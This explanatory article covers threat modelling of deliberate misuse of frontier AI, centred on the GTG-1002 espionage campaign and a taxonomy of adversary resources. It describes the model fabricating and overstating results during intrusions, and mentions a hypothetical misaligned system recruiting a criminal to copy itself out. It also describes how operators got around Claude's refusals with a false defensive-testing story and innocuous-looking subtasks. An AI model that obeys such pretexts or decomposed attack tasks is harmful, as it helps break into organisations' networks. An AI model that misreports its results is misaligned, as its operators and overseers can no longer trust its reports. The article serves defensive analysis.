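# Threat modelling of deliberate human misuse campaigns against frontier AI systems

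## Misuse campaigns and threat models

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance who might attack something, how they would do it and how much harm would follow. Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, borrowed the practice from cybersecurity and national security. They need it because people use their models to harm others, for instance by breaking into computer networks, and also attack the companies themselves, for instance to steal a model. A person, group or state service that deliberately attempts either is an *adversary*. A *threat model* is a stated account of the likely adversaries, what they want, what they can do, which routes they would take and the harm at stake. A *threat scenario* is one concrete story within a threat model, with its own adversary, objective, steps and outcome.

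*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines it similarly but adds that the harm must go against the developer's intent. The paper distinguishes misuse from three other sources of harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an AI system running a power grid overloads a line that was due for maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no change in one person's behaviour would have prevented the harm.

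Harmful human intent separates misuse from misalignment because the two need different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep a dangerous ability out of a person's hands, whereas misalignment requires it to treat its own system as untrustworthy. Real events can mix the two, and Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the company. The distinction is harder to see with AI agents, which are models that run in a loop, use software tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. The test is who set the harmful aim. If an operator sends an agent to break into a network, that is misuse, even if the operator does little afterwards. If the agent breaks in on its own, outside the authority its operator gave it, there is no human adversary, and the event belongs under misalignment or mistakes.

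A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (programs that score prompts and answers for signs of harm), check who opens an account, and ban accounts. Apart from trained refusals, these measures work only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The weights of an *open-weight* model can be downloaded by anyone, so its developer cannot monitor how it is used or withdraw it. A developer also loses this control if someone steals the weights of a closed model, which is why Shah and colleagues count protecting weights among the defences against misuse.

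*Uplift* is how much more an adversary can achieve with a model than with the other means available. A model that explains what any search engine would turn up provides almost no uplift, even if the user goes on to do great damage. Amazon's threshold for dangerous cyber ability, which appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), counts only help beyond publicly available research and tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) divides uplift into speed, scale and depth. An adversary who uses a model to attack thirty organisations by a familiar method, when only three were possible before, has gained in scale but perhaps not at all in depth.

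### What a developer uses a threat model for

Threat modelling helps developers choose which dangerous skills to test for and which attackers to defend against, since they cannot cover all of them. In the procedure of Shah and colleagues, analysts realistically describe the most plausible routes to severe harm, estimate the damage from each, and work out which abilities in a model would signal a real rise in risk. The developer then builds tests for those abilities and sets a score at which misuse becomes a serious possibility. If a model scores lower, the developer can argue that it is incapable of the harm and needs no special safeguards. Safeguards must be in place once models reach the threshold, so the developer bases its timetable on forecasts of when that will happen.

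In one invented scenario, a criminal gang wants to extort money from a chain of clinics. It has people who can write convincing emails and launder money, but nobody who can find their way around an unfamiliar network. The developer therefore tests whether its model can supply that missing skill to people like these, rather than whether it can write emails. If it can, the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, monitors for that kind of work and perhaps restricts the capability to vetted customers. The same scenario guides the security budget, because the weights of a model with this skill are worth stealing. The developer has to judge who would try to steal them, whether the gang or an intelligence service with years to spend on it.

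Threat modelling takes place before anyone has seen the harm. Shah and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma and accept it, because severe harms are too serious to wait for the first instance and learn from it. But a scenario can be wrong, in which case the tests built on it measure the wrong skill. They limit the effect of such errors by concentrating on abilities whose arrival they can foresee, and by having separate teams attack the finished safeguards. They also concede that a company's failure to misuse its own model proves little by itself, since a real adversary may try much harder.

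The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, lists seven components of threat modelling. A developer should:

1. lay out the steps of an attack with the help of established cybersecurity frameworks, such as kill chains;
2. state its assumptions, including the tools, skill and resources an attack requires, and which weaknesses and adversary intentions are in scope;
3. write threat scenarios, usually starting from the worst outcomes;
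4. project how a model could lead to those outcomes, and look for the bottlenecks where its help would matter most;
5. map the other factors that add to the risk, such as common software weaknesses and favoured targets;
6. consider linking each threat model to the capability tests that bear on it;
7. keep revising the whole in the light of incidents and new intelligence.

Finding the bottlenecks probably matters more than any other item on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five independent steps, and that a gang making one attempt has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of four steps and a 10 per cent chance of completing the fifth. Its chance of completing all five is about 6.6 per cent. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to 7.3 per cent, while a model that lifts the hard step to 50 per cent raises it to 33 per cent. Blocking help with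 the easy steps therefore annoys many honest users and adds very little safety.

The Forum points out two remaining gaps in its account. Several of the companies' thresholds are defined by "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but these words have no agreed meaning, so two companies with the same threat model may act differently. The companies' frameworks also focus on unskilled attackers and contain little about how skilled, well-funded groups would use a model. Yet according to Anthropic, such a group ran the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which had become public three months before the Forum's report.

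### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025 and documented it mainly in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's internal name for actors who abuse AI. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

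The operators had built a framework that drove Claude Code, Anthropic's product for writing and running software with Claude. Once an operator entered a target, the framework split the intrusion into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate instances of the model, tracked progress and used each result to shape the next request. The model surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses and tested them, collected passwords, sorted stolen data by intelligence value and wrote up the results for whoever took over next. The tools were mostly open-source programs that professional security testers also use. People approved the move from survey to break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In a shorter account for general readers, Anthropic estimated that people made four to six such decisions per target attacked.

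Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators avoided a refusal by telling the model it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and by giving it tasks that each looked ordinary. They also spread the work over many accounts and hid the origin of their traffic. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described these measures to Congress on 17 December 2025, in a hearing printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

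Anthropic's best-known estimate is that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company based this on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Graham's preliminary estimate was that the model did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. The two estimates roughly agree, because if people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff can handle five to ten times as much. But the full report applies the percentage to "tactical" work, while the shorter account applies it to the whole campaign. The wider claim is harder to defend because people built the framework, which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the hardest part of the system to build.

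Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first offensive activity that it could confirm. The company runs classifiers for cyber misuse and pattern-matching rules of the kind malware hunters use, and one of these systems set off a human investigation. According to the company's report, the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The safeguards had not stopped the group from getting into several networks first.

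Most of the intrusions failed. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which used up some of the time the automation had saved. Graham added that the campaign gained speed and scale but produced no fundamentally new attack technique.

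### The dispute over the evidence

Outside researchers criticised the report within days, mostly because they could not check it. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file traces, which other defenders could use to tell whether the same group had targeted them. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the story "marketing guff" in a BleepingComputer article archived by the AI Incident Database. Anthropic had not answered BleepingComputer's request for technical details. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an alarmed US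 senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies being regulated, were manipulating him.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This answers the complaint that defenders got nothing, but it doesn't help the public judge whether the account is true. Graham testified a month later under oath, which carries legal penalties for deliberate falsehoods, but his testimony came from the same company and relied on the same logs. Anthropic also corrected its first public account, which said the attack made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

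Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group raised a different doubt in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He refused to believe that attackers could get a model to do things nobody else can get it to do. Anthropic's account offers a partial answer, since the operators needed only a false story and many small requests, not one trick that unlocked everything. Without the prompts, it is hard to judge whether that suffices. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, named prompts among the specifics the report lacked.

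Easterly's larger point was that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks the model had sped up and which ones standard tools would have done anyway. This is a point about uplift, though she did not use the word. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, made the same objection in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She said existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar savings, and she found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept. The objection is a good one, because the percentage describes how people and the model divided the work. An ordinary scanning program also does nearly all the work of scanning, and has done so for decades. Measuring uplift would require knowing how the group would have fared with its earlier methods, and Anthropic has published no such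 comparison. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed in the same article that the attacks were trivial, but thought that critics who stopped there had missed what was new, which was that a model directed the sequence. Klein did not claim full autonomy. He said the model reported back after its first survey and went no further until a person had reviewed the result.

The evidence for attributing the campaign to China varies in strength. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and a choice of targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Graham mentioned working hours that fitted the Chinese day, including lunch breaks, and pauses on Chinese national holidays. Hours and holidays are weak evidence alone, because a careful impostor could keep them too. The technical overlaps would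 be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has kept them private. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that independent agencies had not confirmed it at the time. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch it, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. In testimony that also argued for keeping US chip controls, Graham gave a simpler explanation, that the group used the best model available and the controls had kept China from building its equal.

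The public record supports a campaign roughly like the one Anthropic described, but that record relies on Anthropic's own account, and only Anthropic holds the logs. The size of the uplift remains unknown.

### Why the campaign is the unit of analysis

One of the better supported parts of the story is that the attackers split the work into innocent-looking pieces. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University, who thought the autonomy was overstated, told Live Science that he found this detail credible. A *campaign* is a series of connected actions by one adversary towards one objective, sustained over time and adjusted when blocked. (Anthropic sometimes uses the word for the attack on a single target, but here the attacks on all 30 organisations count as one campaign.) The splitting matters a great deal for threat modelling because the malice in GTG-1002 lay in how the requests were connected.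 A reviewer who saw one request to list the services on a network would have had no good reason to object, since security staff make such requests every day.

At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested an instant flag whenever somebody asks a model to find vulnerabilities. That would have caught GTG-1002 early, but it would also flag everyone who looks for vulnerabilities in order to fix them. As the Frontier Model Forum observes, the same ability serves attackers and defenders. Counting suspicious techniques works no better. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave GTG-1002 its highest possible risk score, although the campaign used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them in how its operators chained the techniques together.

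Developers can enforce their rules on individual requests while analysing misuse at the level of the campaign. A refusal or a classifier has to act on a request within seconds, but the pattern of a campaign may take days to emerge. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks some activity, such as ransomware development, at the level of the request, which is sensible where the request is incriminating on its own. For everything else, the developer needs a description of the whole campaign to know which harmless-looking requests to connect, across which accounts and over what period.

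The definition is hard to apply to both very small and very large cases. In the smallest case, one person asks one dangerous question. On its own, this is not a campaign, because nothing is sustained or adjusted, and it may not even be misuse. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. But the question may also be one part of a campaign whose other parts the developer will never see, because they are in other accounts, in a rival's model or offline. The developer has to respond without knowing which of these it faces. It can still use the threat model to work out why the question is dangerous. If the answer would help an adversary past a bottleneck on the way to severe harm, the developer has grounds to refuse everyone, whatever their purpose. If the answer helps only with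 an easy step, refusing hurts honest users more than it hinders adversaries.

The large end of the scale consists of many unconnected users who together cause great harm. Suppose 10,000 swindlers each take an extra 2,000 dollars a year with a model's help. The total is 20 million dollars, as much as one very successful extortion campaign might bring in. But there is no common adversary or objective, and banning any one account removes only a ten-thousandth of the harm. Although each swindler commits misuse, the total looks more like what Shah and colleagues call a structural risk. A developer who ranks campaigns one by one would put each of these users at the bottom of the list and miss the total harm. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh such cumulative uplift to many novices against uplift to one actor who can attack on a large scale. Meta partly addresses this by setting a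 threshold for widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale, however many people commit them. The practical course is to reserve "campaign" for connected action and write a separate threat scenario for unconnected users, with a class of adversary instead of a single one and total harm as the measure.

Analysts have to judge whether separate actions are connected. In September 2026 Anthropic described several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The affiliates had their own tools and ways of working and looked unrelated, but Anthropic treated them as one operation because their approaches and objectives matched. Shared objectives are a reasonable basis for linking actions, but similar methods have become a weaker one. In the same report, Anthropic describes how the operating model of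 GTG-1002 has spread to every class of actor that it investigated, and how freely available frameworks reproduce much of that model. Two unconnected groups may therefore leave much the same traces. Shared stolen passwords, servers or proceeds would be stronger evidence of a single adversary, because unconnected groups do not have these in common.

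## Describing adversaries by their resources

After an attack, investigators can describe the people behind it from traces such as shared servers and stolen passwords. A developer about to release a model has no such traces and doesn't know who will misuse it, but must still decide which adversaries to test for. The developer can describe these people or groups by the resources they would have: skill, colleagues, equipment, money and time.

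In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) proposes a common scheme for these descriptions. He wrote the paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University, chiefly for developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model after release. Zhang wanted to describe people who have not yet acted, whereas ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods that security teams use, records what known attackers did. His scheme has six attributes, with 29 tiers in total. He based them on capacities that recur in earlier work on weapons and cyber threats, including the five classes of attacker that the research organisation RAND uses for the theft of model weights.

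| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: prompts a model through an ordinary interface | Intermediate: runs a model on own machines | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around a model | Expert: alters the weights | Pioneer: goes beyond what the field thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed: knows nothing relevant | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Educated: has some specific expertise, can plan | Skilled: works and troubleshoots alone | Authoritative: has mastery and innovates |
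| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one person, or two to four who do everything | Group: about 4 to 12, informal leadership | Specialised: 12 to 30, defined roles | Structured: 30 to 100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, knowledge outlasts members |
| Operational infrastructure | General: what anyone can buy or download | Privileged: restricted access, often through an institution | Dedicated: own purpose-built facilities | Extensive: large, lasting facilities | (none) |
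| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | High: $1 million to $10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Impulsive: under a day | Expedient: a day to a week | Deliberate: a week to a month | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: over six months |

A profile takes one tier, or a range of tiers, from each row and leaves out intent. The rows allow 12,500 combinations, far more than anyone could test, so a developer has to pick a few and state which ones.

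The separate rows are useful because an adversary can have plenty of one resource and little of another. Zhang compares a lone, radicalised microbiologist, who has months to spare and almost no money, with a gang of five that has money and some skill with AI but knows little about its targets. On a single scale, both would count as moderately capable. But the microbiologist mostly needs help with planning and logistics, while the gang needs knowledge, so a test designed for one will miss how a model helps the other.

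### Where the tiers come from

Zhang adapted the tiers of technical sophistication from STIX, a standard format for sharing threat reports between security teams. For domain knowledge, he used Stuart Dreyfus's account of how adults progress from novice to expert and Harry Collins's work on tacit knowledge, which includes physical skills and shared group knowledge that people can't fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied weapons programmes and found that a lack of tacit knowledge was a binding constraint, even for people with advanced theoretical training.

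The organisational tiers draw on Joshua Kilberg's study of 254 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2007. Each tier adds one property, such as leadership or defined roles. For infrastructure, the first and most important division is between what anyone can get and what only some people may use, such as a university laboratory. The next is whether the group controls the infrastructure, since a university can lock a student out of its laboratory, whereas a group that owns its laboratory does not face that risk.

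The money and time tiers are based on data, though its quality is uneven. Emilie Oftedal studied forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and nearly all cost less than the $50,000 threshold. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. There are few cases at that level, and Zhang calls his top tier preliminary. All of these attackers worked without capable AI models, so the figures may overstate what an attack would cost now if models make some of the work cheaper.

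The figures on time are weaker. A database of 1,360 American terrorism cases had usable dates for only 272. Zhang puts the quartiles for those cases at 20, 95 and 285 days, which would mean that half the plots took more than 95 days. Elsewhere he gives 95 days as the upper end of the interquartile range, which would mean that only a quarter did. For cyberattacks he relies on the security firm Mandiant, whose investigators found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before someone noticed. He concedes that this covers a different phase from planning a bombing. The count also stops at discovery, so it depends on the victims' alertness as well as the intruders' patience.

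Analysts may also disagree about how to apply the tiers, and Zhang's examples suggest they would. The microbiologist in one example has used little beyond consumer chat interfaces but gets tier 2 for technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models. The gang in another rents its infrastructure but gets tier 3, which is for those who own it. Zhang judged the scheme against thirteen published conditions for a good classification and found it met them all. Asking several analysts to code the same adversary separately would be a better test.

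### How twelve developers describe adversaries

Many frontier developers publish a safety policy that states which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Zhang went through the twelve that existed on 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an adversary relating to cyberattacks or to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Eight of the twelve developers describe an adversary who wants such weapons, most of them by education. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert", and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, describes someone with introductory biology. Anthropic refers to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's "novice" has a similar background. Microsoft equates medium skill with a science or engineering education and expertise with a doctorate. Google DeepMind and Meta use looser labels, such as "low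 to medium resourced actors" and "a group with extensive resources". The description from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, covers anyone, expert or not.

The companies describe cyberattackers in less detail. Amazon describes a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work. Google DeepMind refers to "well-resourced state actors", OpenAI to "professional hackers" and G42 to "a determined actor", while Microsoft's descriptions range from a low-skilled actor to "a well-resourced and expert actor". Meta instead measures the difficulty of the work by the time a team of human experts would need, which is a month or more. Anthropic describes no cyber adversary, though it had disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign five months earlier.

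Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no adversary for either kind of harm, and xAI apparently doesn't either. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Minimax have largely not taken part in the exercise. Open-weight developers would have the most difficulty correcting a wrong guess. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Minimax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the companies that signed the 2024 international safety commitments but had published no framework.

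"Well-resourced" could mean $100,000 or $100 million, which is too vague for a tester to design a test around. Magic's cyber threshold of July 2024, from the oldest of the twelve policies, was more specific. It described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who, after spending three months and $1 million on computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester can recruit people with that ability and schedule the three months. At the prices Zhang quotes for spring 2026, $1 million buys 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 330 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) of output from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by Moonshot AI.

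Magic's profile still doesn't say whether the attacker works alone or what counts as a substantial chance. The combination is also odd, since few students have a million dollars and the plots in Oftedal's study almost never cost even $100,000. The profile makes most sense as a generous stand-in for a range of attackers, and it is specific enough that outsiders can say where they think it is wrong. Several developers promise realistic tests, and OpenAI wants to approximate the high end of what attackers would attempt. As Zhang points out, nobody can check such a promise without knowing which attackers the developer has in mind.

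Some of the wording has changed since his survey. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in April and again in May, when it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The version that took effect on 8 July has a footnote describing a "well-resourced team" as one with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international programmes. The footnote specifies the team's money and most of its knowledge, but not its size or how much time it has.

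Zhang's survey reflects company policies as of April and does not cover OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet Californian and European law. That framework lists novices and experts as the adversaries for weapons and adds "small organizations" for cyberattacks, without giving a size. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its main policy in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with fuller frameworks, but criticizes the frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

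Even if developers agreed on the adversary, they would still disagree about the baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. Help that a 2023 model could give would count as uplift under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's.

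### From a profile to a test

Suppose a developer worries about three people who want to cause mass harm with a biological agent. One has a bachelor's degree in biology, and another can run an open-weight model at home. They have $40,000, six months and no access to a laboratory. In the scheme, they are at tier 2 for technical sophistication, domain knowledge and money, tier 1 for organisation and infrastructure, and tier 4 for time. The developer can use these tiers to work out what a fair test must grant them.

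If each of the three works 15 hours a week for 26 weeks, the group has 1,170 hours. A test in which one participant spends a single eight-hour day covers less than 1 per cent of that. Most developers won't delay a release for six months, so they have to break the task into stages and test each one separately, giving participants the finished results of the earlier stages. To account for the adversary's knowledge, Zhang similarly recommends giving participants the steps that the adversary could manage unaided, so that failure at those steps doesn't hide what the model adds. He would also give participants time to get used to the test environment, because a real adversary would have had that time.

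The group's budget determines how many attempts it can make. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 2 per cent chance per attempt, five attempts give about a 10 per cent chance of success and a hundred give 87 per cent. A developer that allows five attempts in testing may therefore judge a model safe when one that allows a hundred would not. If the group spends $5,000 on a model at Kimi K2.5's price of $3 per million output tokens, and each attempt uses 2 million, it can afford about 830 attempts. Testers have often used smaller budgets than that. The UK AI Security Institute found that success on cyber tasks rises with the token budget, which Zhang takes as evidence that earlier tests underestimated attackers.

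But 830 answers are useful only if the group can tell which one is right. If a computer can check the step, such as whether a program runs, the test should allow hundreds of attempts. When checking requires a physical trial, attempts are limited by the number of trials the group can run. If each trial takes two weeks, the group can run thirteen in six months, and the chance of at least one success falls to 23 per cent.

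The profile also determines which tools participants get. They should have what any customer can buy, including web search and the ability to run code, but no institutional equipment. If the model is closed, they should be free to try to get around its refusals with prompts. Zhang suggests matching the effort spent on overcoming refusals to the adversary's technical tier and reserving fine-tuning (further training of the weights) for experts. That would be a mistake with an open-weight model, because even if nobody in this group could train the refusals away, one expert elsewhere could do it and post the result for everyone. The developer should therefore test even beginners with a version that has the refusals removed.

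The group has no expert to help it, so the participants should be recent graduates and the testers should not correct their errors. If $40,000 might buy some professional advice, the developer can grant a fixed number of hours with a specialist and record the decision. RAND researchers whom Zhang cites warn that small differences in participants' expertise and resources can have large effects on the results. If the biologist still worked at a university, for instance, infrastructure would move up a tier, and the test would have to include laboratory equipment.

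Developers should write down the adversary's profile before the test begins. Otherwise, after a bad result, they could be tempted to decide that the adversary was too strong. Medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance for a similar reason, so that they can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. Zhang proposes that developers publish full profiles in their safety policies, and that an outside auditor compare each test with the profiles and file the results in a public register.

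### When the model supplies the skill

Technical sophistication and domain knowledge are both forms of skill, which a capable model provides. If a novice with a model can do what an expert does, it hardly matters which of them a developer plans for, and there is some evidence that models are narrowing this gap. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley in which novices with several language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

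Anthropic has in effect written the objection into its policy. Under that policy, a model reaches the threshold for novel weapons when it can substitute for specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Models can also replace colleagues, if Graham was right that Claude did the work of ten people in GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues have a separate reason, drawn from detected misuse, to question whether technical sophistication shows how dangerous an actor is.

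Zhang counts only the knowledge that an adversary has independently of AI, which gives a developer the baseline needed to measure uplift. But if everyone ends up equally able with AI, that baseline does not help a developer decide which adversary to fear most. For that, the scheme has to rely on resources a model cannot provide, namely money, premises, materials and the patience to go on for months.

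This reply is strong for nuclear weapons. OpenAI points to fissile material, specialised equipment and legal controls, which a conversation with a model cannot get round. The reply is also fairly strong for biological weapons, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the best models scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. But someone who knows the right answer can still ruin the experiment. The reply would weaken if models could run the equipment themselves, a possibility that OpenAI includes in its highest biological tier, because the adversary would then need a laboratory but not people with practical laboratory skills.

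Cyber attackers who use AI need few resources beyond access to a good model and the money to run it. The GTG-1002 operators used mostly free software, and an intrusion requires no materials and little physical space. The model can also supply the sustained effort that an attack would otherwise demand of people. In one sequence, it worked for hours while its operator worked for minutes.

Access may be the more important of the two. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a model to only a small group of vetted customers, and that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. An adversary who cannot pass the vetting must steal access or use a weaker model. That barrier is temporary, since the research institute Epoch AI, as Zhang reports, estimated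 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. His scheme has no row for access, though he designed it so that others could add rows. A row for the models an adversary can access and their safeguards would probably separate cyber adversaries better than technical sophistication does.

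## What a developer can know about intent

Zhang's profiles describe what adversaries have but not what they want. *Intent* is what an adversary wants to bring about and is willing to act on. People easily confuse it with capability, motive and attribution. Suppose a man asks a model to help him get into a hospital's network. His capability is his ability to do it, with or without the model. His intent may be to lock the patient records and demand a ransom, and his motive may be debt or a grudge. Attribution means establishing who he is. A developer can learn one of these and know nothing of the others. For instance, the police might supply his name without knowing whether he is an extortionist or a tester hired by the hospital.

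Motive helps predict how long an adversary will persist. Someone who attacks a hospital because they are in debt will probably move on if the attack becomes too difficult, while someone with a grudge against the hospital may not. In a 1980 report presented in the Nautilus Institute's *Political and Military Intention Estimation*, Frank Stech examined why intelligence analysis succeeds or fails, and urged analysts to define intentions separately from motivations, goals and capabilities.

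Intent can also be conditional. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo sorts states into three groups. Expansionist states are determined to gain power, status quo states want to keep the position they have, and opportunistic states would like more power but won't pursue it when that seems to require large sacrifices. Some users of AI models are similarly opportunistic. Someone who would never spend two years learning to break into networks might try it if a model cut the work to an afternoon. Intent then depends partly on capability, which is a problem for any method that estimates the two separately.

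### Inferring intent from capability

Defence analysts commonly treat threat as capability multiplied by intent. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by J. David Singer, who wrote it as:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

If either capability or intent is zero, so is the threat. Singer wanted to remove the capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

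Singer's formula describes how a state perceives a threat, and both of its factors are estimates. The shortened version, "threat = capability × intent", omits this. Suppose an analyst rates an adversary's capability at 0.8 but can only place intent somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1. The product then lies between 0.0008 and 0.08, a hundredfold range that comes entirely from uncertainty about intent.

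After the First World War, the US Army tried to plan without guessing the enemy's intent. Harold Kehm described the change in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a mid-1950s article that the CIA later declassified. Officers had previously estimated the enemy's mission and deduced his next moves from it, which the reformers regarded as clairvoyance. Under the new "capabilities doctrine", the intelligence officer listed what the enemy could do, and the commander tested each of his own plans against every item on the list. One instructor defended the doctrine with the story of a German general who changed his mind four times in a day and issued three different orders, so that an officer who judged his intent correctly in the morning would have been wrong by the afternoon.

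Under the doctrine, the intelligence officer was still supposed to say which enemy actions were more probable, wherever he had evidence. Kehm complained that people forgot this. He was answering Colonel Kirtland, who had argued that a commander who plans on capabilities alone needs superior forces, always decides cautiously, and neglects capabilities the enemy has yet to acquire. Kehm thought these arguments had serious weaknesses but agreed that an estimate should consider both capabilities and intentions. Kirtland's objections also apply to AI developers. Few have enough staff to guard against everything their models could do, and excessive caution produces a model that refuses too much.

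Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge each other's intentions. She examined British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Intelligence services inferred intentions mostly from counts of weapons and troops, which they had the data and expertise to track. Political leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on impressions from personal meetings, including the other leader's tone of voice. Many theorists expect observers to be convinced by actions that would harm a state too much to be worth taking as a bluff. But Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, saw even the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as mere opportunism, and Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, continued to believe the Soviet Union was expansionist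 despite Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions.

She also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, and then inferred Soviet intentions from the projected forces. An AI developer can make the same mistake. It may test a model for help with biological weapons because it assumes that somebody wants them, and then treat a high score as evidence that somebody does.

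Yarhi-Milo's British case suggests that both methods can fail badly, although she did not ask who had judged correctly. In April 1938 the chiefs of staff calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Neville Chamberlain, meanwhile, gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, but the war began in September 1939.

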